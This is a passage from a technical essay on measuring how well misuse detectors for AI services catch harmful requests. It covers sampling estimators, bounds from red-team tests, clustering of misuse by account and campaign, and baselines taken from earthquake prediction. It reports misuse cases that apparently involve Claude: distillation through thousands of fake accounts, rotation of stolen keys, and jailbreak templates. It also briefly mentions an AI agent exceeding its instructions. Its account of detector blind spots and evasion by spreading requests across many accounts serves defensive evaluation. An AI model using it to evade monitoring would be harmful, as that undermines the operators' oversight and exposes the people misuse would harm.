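Random sampling uses nearly all its labels on obviously harmless exchanges. It is better to concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the flagging threshold. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misses are in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged traffic, which is about 100,000 exchanges. An operator who labels a random 10,000 of these will find about eight harmful ones, while 10,000 labels spread over all unflagged traffic would find 0.1 on average.

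The operator must then correct for having looked harder in some places than in others. Let $y_i$ be 1 if labelled exchange $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $p_i$ be the probability with which the operator selected it. The estimated number of misses is

$$\hat M=\sum_i\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

The sum runs over the labelled exchanges. In the top 1%, the operator selected one exchange in ten, so each harmful one found counts as ten, and finding eight gives an estimate of 80 misses. If the operator labels another 20,000 of the remaining 9.9 million exchanges, each harmful one found there counts as 494.

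| Use of 30,000 labels | Harmful exchanges found, on average | Standard error of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.3 | 182 |
| 10,000 in the top 1%, 20,000 elsewhere | 8 | 103 |

The number of finds rises 27-fold, but the standard error falls by less than half. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 20 misses with low scores. In 96% of samples, the operator finds none of them and estimates the hit rate at about 92%. In most of the others, the operator finds one, which adds 494 to the estimated number of misses and lowers the estimated hit rate to about 61%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but most samples make the detector look slightly better than it is. The standard error is smallest, about 97, if the operator uses only a sixth of the labels on the top 1%.

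Sampling by score doesn't improve the guaranteed minimum hit rate either. If the 20,000 labels outside the top 1% are all clean, the rule of three still allows about 1,480 misses there. Adding the estimated 80 misses gives a minimum hit rate of 37%, lower than the 47% from the purely random sample. Sampling by score estimates near misses well, but an operator who wants to rule out a large blind spot needs many random labels from the low-scoring traffic.

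*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) develops a more general version. They divide the traffic into groups, sample units within each group with probabilities that depend on a score, weight each result by the inverse of its selection probability, and average the group estimates in proportion to group size. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, but every unit that could be an error must have some chance of selection, the weighted results must have finite variance, the draws within a group must be independent, and the labels must be correct.

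They also give each group labels in proportion to its size, since nobody knows in advance which groups vary most. Under that rule, the top 1% would get only 300 of the 30,000 labels, so any improvement would have to come from the unequal probabilities within groups. The plan in the table doesn't follow this rule, so their proofs of improvement don't cover it, though its estimate is still unbiased.

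In experiments on six datasets, the method usually did better than random sampling. With 100 labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On another set of digits, it did worse than score-based sampling without groups. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro expect this when the groups or scores carry little information about the errors. The gains over random sampling may not carry over to misuse, because the lowest error rate in any of their datasets was 0.44%, more than 400 times the miss rate in the running example.

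*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the idea on recall by simulating a classification task with few positive cases and a true recall of 95.0%. It drew 60 cases from each of ten groups and repeated this 1,000 times. Random and grouped sampling both gave the correct recall on average, but grouping reduced the reported spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

An operator can also select exchanges by the score of a second detector that works differently. This may give a high chance of selection to some exchanges that the first detector ranks near the bottom. The same formula applies.

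### Red-team attacks and invented cases

An operator can avoid searching unflagged traffic for missed harm by testing the detector on cases already known to be harmful, where every label helps measure the hit rate. If the detector catches all of 300 such cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate on cases of this kind at 1% or less, a much tighter bound than 30,000 labels of unflagged traffic could give.

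Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result proves about an AI system. The calculation applies equally to a detector, with a miss as the failure. Suppose that the failure rate is either $p$ or half of $p$, and that both are equally likely at first. After $n$ independent attempts without a failure, the odds of the higher rate change by the factor

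$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

A clean result is strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. The public test set AdvBench has 520 attempts. With that many attempts and $p=1\%$, the factor is 0.07, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. With $p=0.1\%$, the factor is 0.77, so the probability falls only to about 44%.

Kaur also calculates how often a test would come out clean by luck:

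| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items. If an attack gets past a detector once in 10,000 attempts, a test of that size will show no failures four times out of five. Someone who automates the attack and tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

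When failures are rare, we learn more from a failure than from a clean run. With 520 attempts, the two are equally informative at a failure rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence, contrary to the common view that a test without failures proves nothing.

These calculations count independent attempts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt. How much a failed campaign proves depends on how often the same red team would beat a weak detector and a good one. If it beats weak detectors 90% of the time and good ones 10% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the detector is weak by a factor of nine. If it still beats weak detectors 90% of the time but beats good ones 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants red teams to report their success rate against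 a system known to be weak, and finds that almost no laboratory does.

A test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on failures in deployment unless we assume that the test resembles deployment, because it may contain hardly any of the cases on which the system fails. Kaur found that two popular sets of attack prompts differ clearly from ordinary chatbot queries, but we can infer little from this about whether they resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

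The direction of the bias depends on who wrote the cases. Red-team attacks probably make a detector look worse than it is against ordinary misuse, as with Anthropic's classifiers, while invented cases can make it look better. In the text-safety audit described earlier, Tuzhykov used two families of language models to write nearly all the cases, and the service caught 94% of the harmful cases from one family and 90% from the other. It caught only 19 of 28, or 68%, from a third family that Tuzhykov had held back as a check. The overall hit rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Across all languages, the service caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of reports by third parties about someone else's ongoing harm.

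### Intervals for small counts

Known harmful cases are often so few that chance alone can make a detector look excellent. Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20, a hit rate of 90%. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from 77% to 103%, and no detector can catch more than everything. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $\hat h$ for the observed hit rate, $n$ for the number of harmful cases and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

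$$\frac{\hat h+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 18 hits in 20 cases, the Wilson limits are 70% and 97%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true hit rate, is a little wider, from 68% to 99%. With the running example's 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, the detector could be missing between about 30 and 300 of them by the Wilson limits. With 180 hits in 200 cases, the Wilson interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. For Tuzhykov's 19 of 28, it runs from 49% to 82%.

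All of these intervals assume independent cases. They are too narrow if, for example, ten of the 20 cases come from the same account.

### Labels from a stronger classifier

A cheaper way to label live traffic is to run a larger model over it and assume that everything the model flags is harmful. A hit rate calculated from these labels measures how often the detector agrees with the larger model, not how often it catches harm.

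Suppose the larger model catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in a day. The detector catches 720 of those 800, and 20 of the 200 that the larger model misses. Its hit rate measured against the larger model is 720/800, or 90%, but its true hit rate is 740/1,000, or 74%. Both models miss the other 180 of those 200 exchanges, so the data doesn't show them as harmful, and running the larger model on more traffic won't reveal them.

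Errors in the other direction can be even larger. If the model also wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, it adds about 5,000 false labels to the 800 true ones. If the detector flags 720 of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones, its measured hit rate is 1,220/5,800, or 21%. A detector that correctly ignores harmless traffic then scores worse than one that repeats the larger model's mistakes. People can remove the false labels by reading what the larger model flagged, but this doesn't recover the harm that both models missed.

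Estimating that number from the overlap gives too low a figure, because exchanges that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, especially if developers trained both on similar examples. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the two models' errors were unrelated, there would be 740 × 800 / 720, or about 822, harmful exchanges in total, but there are actually 1,000.

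### A flag rate of 3.00% that shrinks to 0.90%

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran into most of these problems when they tried to measure how often users insult, threaten or try to coerce chatbots. They examined 1.5 million English messages that users wrote in 2023 on a public site for comparing models. They used two detectors, a list of word patterns and the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's moderation classifier. In total, 3.00% of messages triggered at least one detector.

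They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge samples of the flagged messages, then multiplied the number of flags in each group by the share that the model confirmed:

| Flagged by | Messages | Confirmed share | Implied genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Moderation classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 (3.00%) | | 13,470 (0.90%) |

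The corrected rate of 0.90% has a 95% interval of 0.82% to 0.99%, which reflects only the uncertainty about false alarms. Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives $\pi h$, the harm that the detectors caught as a share of all traffic. Getting the prevalence $\pi$ requires dividing by the hit rate $h$, which the correction doesn't provide.

As a first step towards estimating the hit rate, one member of Zeng's team read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, Wilson interval 5.5% to 30.6%). If those 29 were typical of unflagged messages, the detectors missed mistreatment in about 13% of all traffic, more than fourteen times the corrected rate. Even at the lower limit of the interval, they would have missed it in about 5% of traffic.

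The 29 messages are unlikely to be typical, since they come from three small stretches of the data and three of the four cases were templates, which users copy from one another. So 13% isn't a usable estimate. But the probe makes it hard to treat 0.90% as the true prevalence, and Zeng and colleagues describe the detectors' recall as materially incomplete. They also caution that people who visit a site to test models behave differently from ordinary users.

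The confirmed shares also depend on the judge. One of the researchers reread 55 messages flagged for profanity and counted nine as genuine, while Claude counted six. The sample is tiny, but if a person would also confirm 50% more cases than Claude in the other groups, the corrected rate would be about 1.35%, well outside the published interval.

### User reports and later investigations

Reports from victims, other users or the police are valuable because they identify cases without relying on a classifier to find them first. However, the share of reported cases that the detector had flagged is not a hit rate.

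Investigations usually start from a flag, which makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 500 of 1,000 harmful exchanges. If investigators confirm half of the flagged ones and learn of one in twenty of the others, they will record 250 hits and 25 misses, an apparent hit rate of 91%. Outside complaints can have the opposite bias. If the detector blocks what it flags, only the attacks it misses succeed, so an operator who learns about attacks only from their victims would find a hit rate of zero.

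Drug regulators distrust this kind of data for a similar reason. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance advises companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports doctors and patients send in. If a side effect never appeared in the trials, the guidance tells companies to apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients, even though this can overstate how common it is.

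A report is still the best evidence that a particular kind of miss exists, and it gives the operator something to search for. In the Deal Genius case, a single keyword search aimed at a suspected gap found far more relevant documents than the random sample did. An operator who learns of one missed attack can search old traffic for similar requests and add any it finds to the test set. These requests should stay out of the weighted estimate above, because the operator didn't select them with a known probability.

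## When a few accounts send most of the harmful requests

Most of the calculations so far treat harmful requests as independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, many harmful requests often come from one account or organised campaign, or within a single afternoon. The hit rate therefore depends heavily on whether one counts requests, accounts or campaigns, and a test set with a thousand harmful requests may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

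### Evidence of clustering

The largest known clusters come from distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to Chinese AI developers. They reached Claude through fake accounts, largely to train their own models on its answers:

| Developer | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3,000,000 | About 860 |
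| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |

Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A detector would probably have caught nearly all of these requests if it recognised the prompt, and might have missed nearly all of them if it didn't.

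Anthropic also describes an app studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. These cases show that clusters can be enormous, but not how common clusters that large are, because Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical misuse.

A more general figure comes from Anthropic's forecast for Fable 5's restriction on building competing models, which also included the 0.03% of traffic mentioned earlier. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations", according to the first version of the system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

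The estimate covers all requests that the restriction would affect, whether or not they are known to be harmful. Organisations also differ greatly in size. If the affected organisations send 5% of all traffic, the restriction would still affect only 0.6% of their requests.

In public chat logs, flagged messages also cluster by text. In their study of abuse aimed at chatbots, described earlier, Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of an earlier flagged message. Their word patterns flagged 6,403 jailbreaks (prompts meant to override a model's restrictions), but these contained only 2,199 different texts, and one template accounted for 191 of them. The copies may come from different people, since people share popular jailbreaks, but a detector that reads only the text will give every copy the same score.

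The copies also exaggerated the difference between models. The share of opening messages flagged as harassment was 35.8 times as high for the most abused model as for the least abused one. After Zeng and colleagues removed duplicate openings, the ratio fell to 15.4.

### Hit rates by request and by account

Suppose that the 1,000 harmful requests in the running example come from 20 accounts. Each account sends 500 requests that day, 50 of them harmful, so together they send 0.1% of the traffic and all of the harm. (Even a rule that reads no content and flags whatever follows a known harmful request from the same account could do well here.)

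Suppose 20 accounts each send 50 harmful requests, and a detector flags 90% of those requests. It may have missed five requests from every account, or all 50 from each of two accounts. If an account counts as caught once the detector flags any of its harmful requests, the hit rate by account is 100% in the first case and 90% in the second, where two accounts got everything they asked for.

The gap is much larger when some accounts send far more harmful requests than others. If one account sent 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, a detector that flagged only those 900 would have a hit rate of 90% by request and 5% by account. A detector that flagged one harmful request from each of the 20 accounts would have a hit rate of 2% by request and 100% by account.

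The flagged share also depends on whether it counts requests or accounts. Suppose the service has 500,000 accounts, and a typical one sends 20 requests a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request and false alarms that fall at random, about 2% of harmless accounts get at least one flag a day. The operator would have to investigate almost 10,000 harmless accounts to find 20 offenders.

Requiring several flags before anyone looks at an account helps enormously under these assumptions. The last two columns show how many of the 20 harmful accounts the operator would find with a good detector and with a very poor one:

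| Flags required | Harmless accounts flagged | Found at a 90% hit rate per request | Found at a 10% hit rate per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 9,900 | 20 | 19.9 |
| 2 | About 94 | 20 | 19.3 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 20 | 17.8 |

A detector that misses nine out of ten harmful requests can therefore find most of the people who send them. But the table's figures are calculated as if false alarms and misses were independent from one request to the next, which is far too optimistic. A virologist who asks 20 questions about viruses may trigger 20 flags. If the day's 9,999 false alarms came from 500 such people, requiring three flags per account would exclude hardly any of these people, and only about 4% of the flagged accounts would be harmful.

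### Catching a campaign by chance

Counting campaigns instead of requests also makes random flagging look much better. Suppose a campaign of $m$ harmful requests counts as caught once any of them is flagged. By the same formula as for flagged sessions, a random flagger that flags each request with probability $q$ catches the campaign with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010) derive this formula in *Targeted Event Detection* for alarms on streams of data, such as sensor readings from a patient in intensive care. They count an event as detected if at least one alarm goes off within a set time window after the event starts. Their baseline raises alarms at random, regardless of the data. In the formula, $m$ is the number of moments in the window.

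| Harmful requests in the campaign | Chance of catching it at a flagged share of 0.1% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A detector that catches 63% of campaigns of 1,000 requests while flagging 0.1% of traffic therefore does no better than random flagging, even though its gain appears to be about 630. For campaigns, evaluators should compare the detector's catch rate with the rate the formula above gives for each campaign's actual size.

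The result also depends on which flags lead staff to read the whole account. If a flag on any request does, harmful or not, each of the 20 accounts in the example has 500 chances a day to be flagged. A random flagger would then find about eight of them at a flagged share of 0.1%, compared with one if only flags on harmful requests count.

These figures assume that whoever reads a flagged request recognises the harm. In the dating-app scheme, Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", because the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role play. If a reviewer recognises a harmful request with probability $r$, the chance of catching the campaign falls to $1-(1-qr)^m$. If reviewers recognise one in ten of the harmful requests they read, the chance of catching a campaign of 1,000 requests at a flagged share of 0.1% is less than 10%.

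The formula gives another reason to doubt that known campaigns are typical. At a flagged share of 0.1%, random flagging would flag at least one exchange from about 94% of accounts with 2,800 exchanges each, as in the Zhipu campaign, but from only about 5% of accounts with 56, as in Moonshot's. Large campaigns are easier to find, so they will be overrepresented among the campaigns a company has found.

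### How a useful detector can lose to a random one

Stuetzle and colleagues simulated a detector that used a standard statistical test for any change in the data. Although it had some ability to recognise events, it did only slightly better than the monkey at very low false-alarm rates and worse at moderate ones.

The cause was correlation between successive scores. If the detector's score was low at the start of an event, it tended to stay low, so the detector missed the event. If the score was high, the detector raised many alarms for the same event, but only one counted. When the researchers drew fresh data for each score, which removed the correlation, the detector beat the monkey at every false-alarm rate. A detector trained on labelled examples of the events did much better than the monkey even with correlated scores.

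A misuse detector can do much better than random flagging by request but slightly worse by account. Suppose 20 accounts each send 50 harmful requests, and an account counts as caught if at least one of them is flagged. A detector that flags 0.1% of traffic has a 4% chance of recognising each account, and it flags all 50 harmful requests from any account it recognises. Its expected hit rate by request is 4%, which is 40 times that of a random flagger with the same budget. It also catches 4% of the accounts on average, slightly less than the random flagger's 4.9%.

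An operator could reduce this waste by limiting how many flags from one account go to reviewers and using the rest of the review budget on other accounts. That would lower the hit rate counted by request and probably raise the hit rate counted by account. The limit makes sense if one confirmed hit is enough to ban an account, but not if the flags themselves block harmful answers.

### Why 1,000 requests can count as 39

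Clustering also makes a measured hit rate less certain. If a detector misses one request from an account, it is more likely to miss the next, because the same person is probably asking about the same subject in the same style. The second request therefore adds less information about the hit rate than a request from a different account would.

Suppose that $k$ accounts send $m$ harmful requests each, that the hit rate is $h$, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between hits on two requests from the same account. The hits in one account then have a variance of $mh(1-h)$ from the individual requests, plus $m(m-1)\rho h(1-h)$ from the pairs. Adding up independent accounts and dividing by the square of the total number of requests gives the variance of the measured hit rate:

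$$\frac{h(1-h)}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent requests. Statisticians call the part in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the number of independent requests that would be equally informative.

In the example, $m$ is 50 and $k$ is 20. If $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is $1+49\times0.5=25.5$, so the 1,000 requests count as about 39. With a measured hit rate of 90%, the approximate 95% margins are:

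| Correlation within an account | Design effect | Equivalent independent requests | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2 points |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 671 | ±2 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | ±9 points |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | ±13 points |

The last margin goes above 100%, and the Wilson interval used earlier is better for such small effective samples. For 39 independent requests, it runs from about 77% to 96%.

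With a correlation of 0.5, a detector that misses one harmful request from an account has a 55% chance of missing another, compared with 10% if misses were independent. A correlation that high seems plausible for an account that always uses the same trick. For exact copies, as in Zeng and colleagues' data, the correlation is 1 for a detector that reads only the text. Their 6,403 jailbreak flags therefore contain at most 2,199 separate tests of such a detector.

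Collecting more requests from the same accounts hardly helps. With $\rho=0.5$, collecting ten times as many requests from each of the 20 accounts would raise the effective number only from 39.2 to 39.9, and it cannot exceed $k/\rho$, or 40. Adding another 20 accounts with 50 requests each would double the original 39.2. An evaluator with a limited labelling budget should therefore look for new offenders before labelling more requests from known ones.

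Harmful requests provide even less information when some accounts send many more of them than others. A common approximation replaces $m$ in the design effect with the average account size weighted by requests, $\sum m_i^2/\sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number of harmful requests from account $i$. If one account sent 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and the other 19 sent equal shares of the rest, that average is about 810. At $\rho=0.5$, the 1,000 requests would give the evaluator about as much information as two or three independent ones.

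### Resampling by account

An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can still calculate an interval by resampling whole accounts. In the example, the evaluator draws 20 accounts at random from the 20 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some accounts appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates the hit rate over all harmful requests from the accounts drawn. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the hit rates form the interval.

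For the detector that caught every harmful request from 18 accounts and none from the other two, resampling individual requests gives an interval of about 88% to 92% for the share caught. Resampling accounts gives 75% to 100%, because some draws include the two missed accounts five times in total and others include neither. If the 100 misses were instead scattered at random among the accounts, both methods would give about 88% to 92%. Resampling by account therefore widens the interval only when the misses cluster in particular accounts.

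Resampling is unreliable with very few accounts, and it can't reflect kinds of misuse missing from the sample. If the detector caught all 1,000 requests, every resample would also have a hit rate of 100%, so the interval would have no width. The rule of three gives a more realistic limit if the evaluator applies it to accounts. A detector with no misses across 20 accounts could still miss up to about 15% of accounts, whereas no misses across 1,000 independent requests would limit the miss rate to 0.3%.

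If one organisation controls many accounts, an evaluator should resample campaigns rather than accounts, because thousands of accounts that send Alibaba's fixed prompt are close to a single test of the detector. Developers should also split training and test data by campaign. A detector trained on some requests from a campaign and tested on others may simply recognise the campaign, and its hit rate on new campaigns could be much lower.

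A few organisations may also produce most of the false alarms, so false alarms need the same treatment. The flagged share may be exact for one month and still predict the next month poorly if a large biology customer joins or leaves. Resampling organisations would show how much the share depends on a few of them.

### Choosing the unit

An operator should count requests if it wants to keep harmful answers from reaching users, because each answer can do damage, and count accounts if it is deciding whom to ban. Anthropic counted accounts in a study of 832 that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarized the activity in each. Accounts are probably also the better unit for planning reviewers' work, since reading 50 flagged requests from one person takes less time than reading one from each of 50 people.

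A hit rate by account can still be misleading, because banning accounts may not stop a campaign. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Each ban would count as a hit, even though the campaign continued.

One account can also contain the traffic of many people. Anthropic found an account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In another case, a hacktivist spent a month rotating between stolen access keys, so the harmful requests blended in with the owners' requests. Treating such an account as a single offender would fail to separate the thief's requests from the owner's.

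Grouping accounts into campaigns solves some of these problems but gives the evaluator a lot of discretion. If the evaluator counts the 20 accounts in the example as one campaign, a single flag gives a hit rate of 100%. The evaluator should therefore choose the grouping rule before seeing which requests the detector flagged.

As with sessions, a flag on a campaign may come too late to prevent the harm. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An evaluator could count only flags raised within the first hour, or report how many harmful requests the model answered before the first flag.

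Most operators do best to report hit rates both by request and by campaign, and to measure the workload for both as the share of requests flagged. A high rate by request and a low one by campaign suggests the detector catches a few prolific offenders and misses many small ones. The opposite pattern may be good enough for finding offenders, but not for blocking their requests.

### Detectors that look across sessions

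A detector that scores each conversation separately can miss harm spread across several sessions. An operator can instead score the account's whole recent history, most simply by counting flags, as in the example above. Averaging the scores is usually worse because harmless requests dilute the harmful ones. In the example, 450 of the 500 requests from each harmful account are harmless.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose keeping a list of what the AI system has produced for each user. Experts first break several kinds of attack into components. After each session, the detector adds any components it finds to the user's list. It flags the user once the list contains a large enough share of any one attack's components. Harmless and repeated sessions add nothing to the list, so they can't dilute the evidence.

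But because the list only grows, a long-lived account may collect many components for unrelated and legitimate reasons, especially if it belongs to a busy company or is shared by a dozen customers. The evaluator therefore needs to measure false alarms on accounts of different ages and sizes. Isak and Dressman also assume that an attacker keeps to one user ID, but many of the campaigns above used more than one.

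Anthropic has built a commercial system that looks for patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced it in September 2026 as a way to detect misuse while the customer, rather than Anthropic, stores the data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), the system looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. A change in an account's behaviour over time can reveal a thief even if each request looks ordinary.

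The system went into public beta on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must keep prompts and responses from the Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, and that software run by the cloud provider occasionally scans them. When the software finds a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) says that this record contains no prompts or responses, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations. The customer's own security team has to investigate.

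This arrangement suits cases where a key is stolen or an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the evidence is likely to be in one customer's traffic. It may be less suitable for a campaign spread over thousands of accounts at different organisations, unless Anthropic can link the accounts from the limited information it receives about each case.

The system also excludes some traffic. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi lists exclusions including uploaded files, the results of batch requests, and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Abdullahi also suggests that customers assign a team to review flagged transcripts and respond within seven days. That may be enough to find a compromised account, but it would be far too slow to stop an intrusion that takes three hours.

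The flagged share for such a system should be reported over a stated period, because every scan is another chance for a false alarm. Successive scans cover much of the same stored traffic and are likely to repeat the same mistakes, so the operator should count the distinct accounts flagged over a month instead of adding up the counts from each scan.

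## Baselines that are harder to beat than random flagging

A random flagger's hit rate equals its flagged share on average, but it varies by chance from test to test. An evaluator has to know how large this variation usually is before concluding that a detector beats random flagging. Even a detector that clearly beats it may work by something much simpler than recognising harmful content.

### What beating the diagonal proves

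If a random flagger flags each unit with probability $q$ and the test contains $n$ harmful units, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution with mean $nq$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$. *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* uses this distribution to test a single alarm.

If a test contains 20 harmful exchanges and 10% of traffic is flagged at random, the flags catch two harmful exchanges on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. They catch four or more in 13% of tests and five or more in 4.3%. A detector must therefore catch at least five to beat random flagging at the usual 5% significance level.

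This holds only if the evaluator fixed the threshold in advance. A chart in *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* shows the limits for 1%, 5% and 10% significance on the Molchan diagram. Each limit applies to one flagged share at a time, and a useless detector has many chances to cross it along its curve. For independent events, Molchan corrects for this by using the distribution of the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal. With 20 harmful exchanges, that gap must reach about 26 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who chose to flag 10% of traffic because that setting looked best would need eight hits instead of five.

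The test becomes very easy to pass when there are more harmful units. At the running example's flagged share of 0.109%, a random flagger catches about one of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. A detector that caught four would beat it at the 5% significance level while missing 99.6% of the harmful exchanges.

Beating the diagonal shows that flags and harm coincide more often than they would by chance, but not why. Jackson (1996), in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, points out that predicting an earthquake means claiming that its probability is temporarily higher than normal, which requires knowing the normal probability. The diagonal treats harm as equally likely everywhere, but neither earthquakes nor misuse are evenly distributed.

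### Luen and Stark's automatic alarm

Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, argue that a common way of testing predictions gives credit for something everybody already knows. Their argument has four premises:

1. Earthquakes cluster in time as well as in space. Large ones almost always have aftershocks, and some have foreshocks.
2. The common test holds a set of predictions fixed and counts how many would have succeeded if earthquakes had struck at random times. Randomising the times removes the clustering.
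3. A rule that raises an alarm after every earthquake will therefore succeed more often on the real record than on the randomised ones.
4. Such a rule uses no insight into earthquakes beyond the fact that they cluster.

A method can therefore pass the test without any meaningful skill. The test also has a more fundamental flaw, which is that it holds the predictions fixed. Most forecasters look at recent earthquakes, so if the earthquakes had come at other times, the predictions would have been different too.

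To demonstrate this, Luen and Stark applied an automatic alarm to a worldwide catalogue. After every earthquake above a threshold magnitude, the rule predicted another within 21 days and 50 kilometres. A stricter version counted a success only if no larger earthquake had struck nearby in the previous 21 days, so that a main shock got no credit for its own aftershocks. They then shuffled the times of the earthquakes 1,000 times, keeping places and magnitudes as they were, and counted the strict version's successes each time:

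| Period | Minimum magnitude | Earthquakes | Successes | Strict successes | Most in any shuffle | P-value (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 95 | 30 | 28 | Below 0.001 |
| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 320 | 85 | 48 | Below 0.001 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 114 | 29 | 19 | Below 0.001 |

The rule passed in all four cases. In the third row, its alarms covered at most 0.036% of the world's surface and time, so even the strict version, with a hit rate of 4.2%, had a gain of at least 117. Much of that gain comes from location alone, because the alarms cover places where earthquakes are common. The shuffles keep this advantage, which is why one of them reached 48 successes.

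Luen and Stark propose leaving the earthquake record unchanged and comparing a method with the automatic alarm instead. Their analogy is a weather forecaster who must beat the rule "if it rains today, predict that it will rain tomorrow". They call it a straw man to compare a method with predictions that ignore past earthquakes.

If the automatic alarm raises more alarms than the method under test, the evaluator can toss a biased coin after each earthquake and raise an alarm only on heads. Luen and Stark call this a semi-automatic alarm. For a misuse detector, the evaluator can set the coin's bias so that the baseline flags the same share of traffic as the detector.

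### The dispute over the VAN predictions

Automatic alarms had already played a part in a dispute about Greece. Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, whose initials gave the VAN method its name, issued predictions based on electrical signals in the ground. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, examined 28 of them from 1987 to 1989 and then tried an alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the same catalogue:

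| | VAN | Alarm after each earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 28 | 46 |
| Earthquakes predicted | 7 | 7 |
| Expected by chance | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Gain | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Probability of seven or more by chance | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Without using any electrical measurements, the automatic alarm predicted as many earthquakes as VAN, and its alarms covered less space and time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kagan adjusted two settings of the automatic alarm until it reached seven successes. But VAN's proponents had also adjusted their rules after the fact, and by Kagan's count those rules had at least six adjustable parameters.

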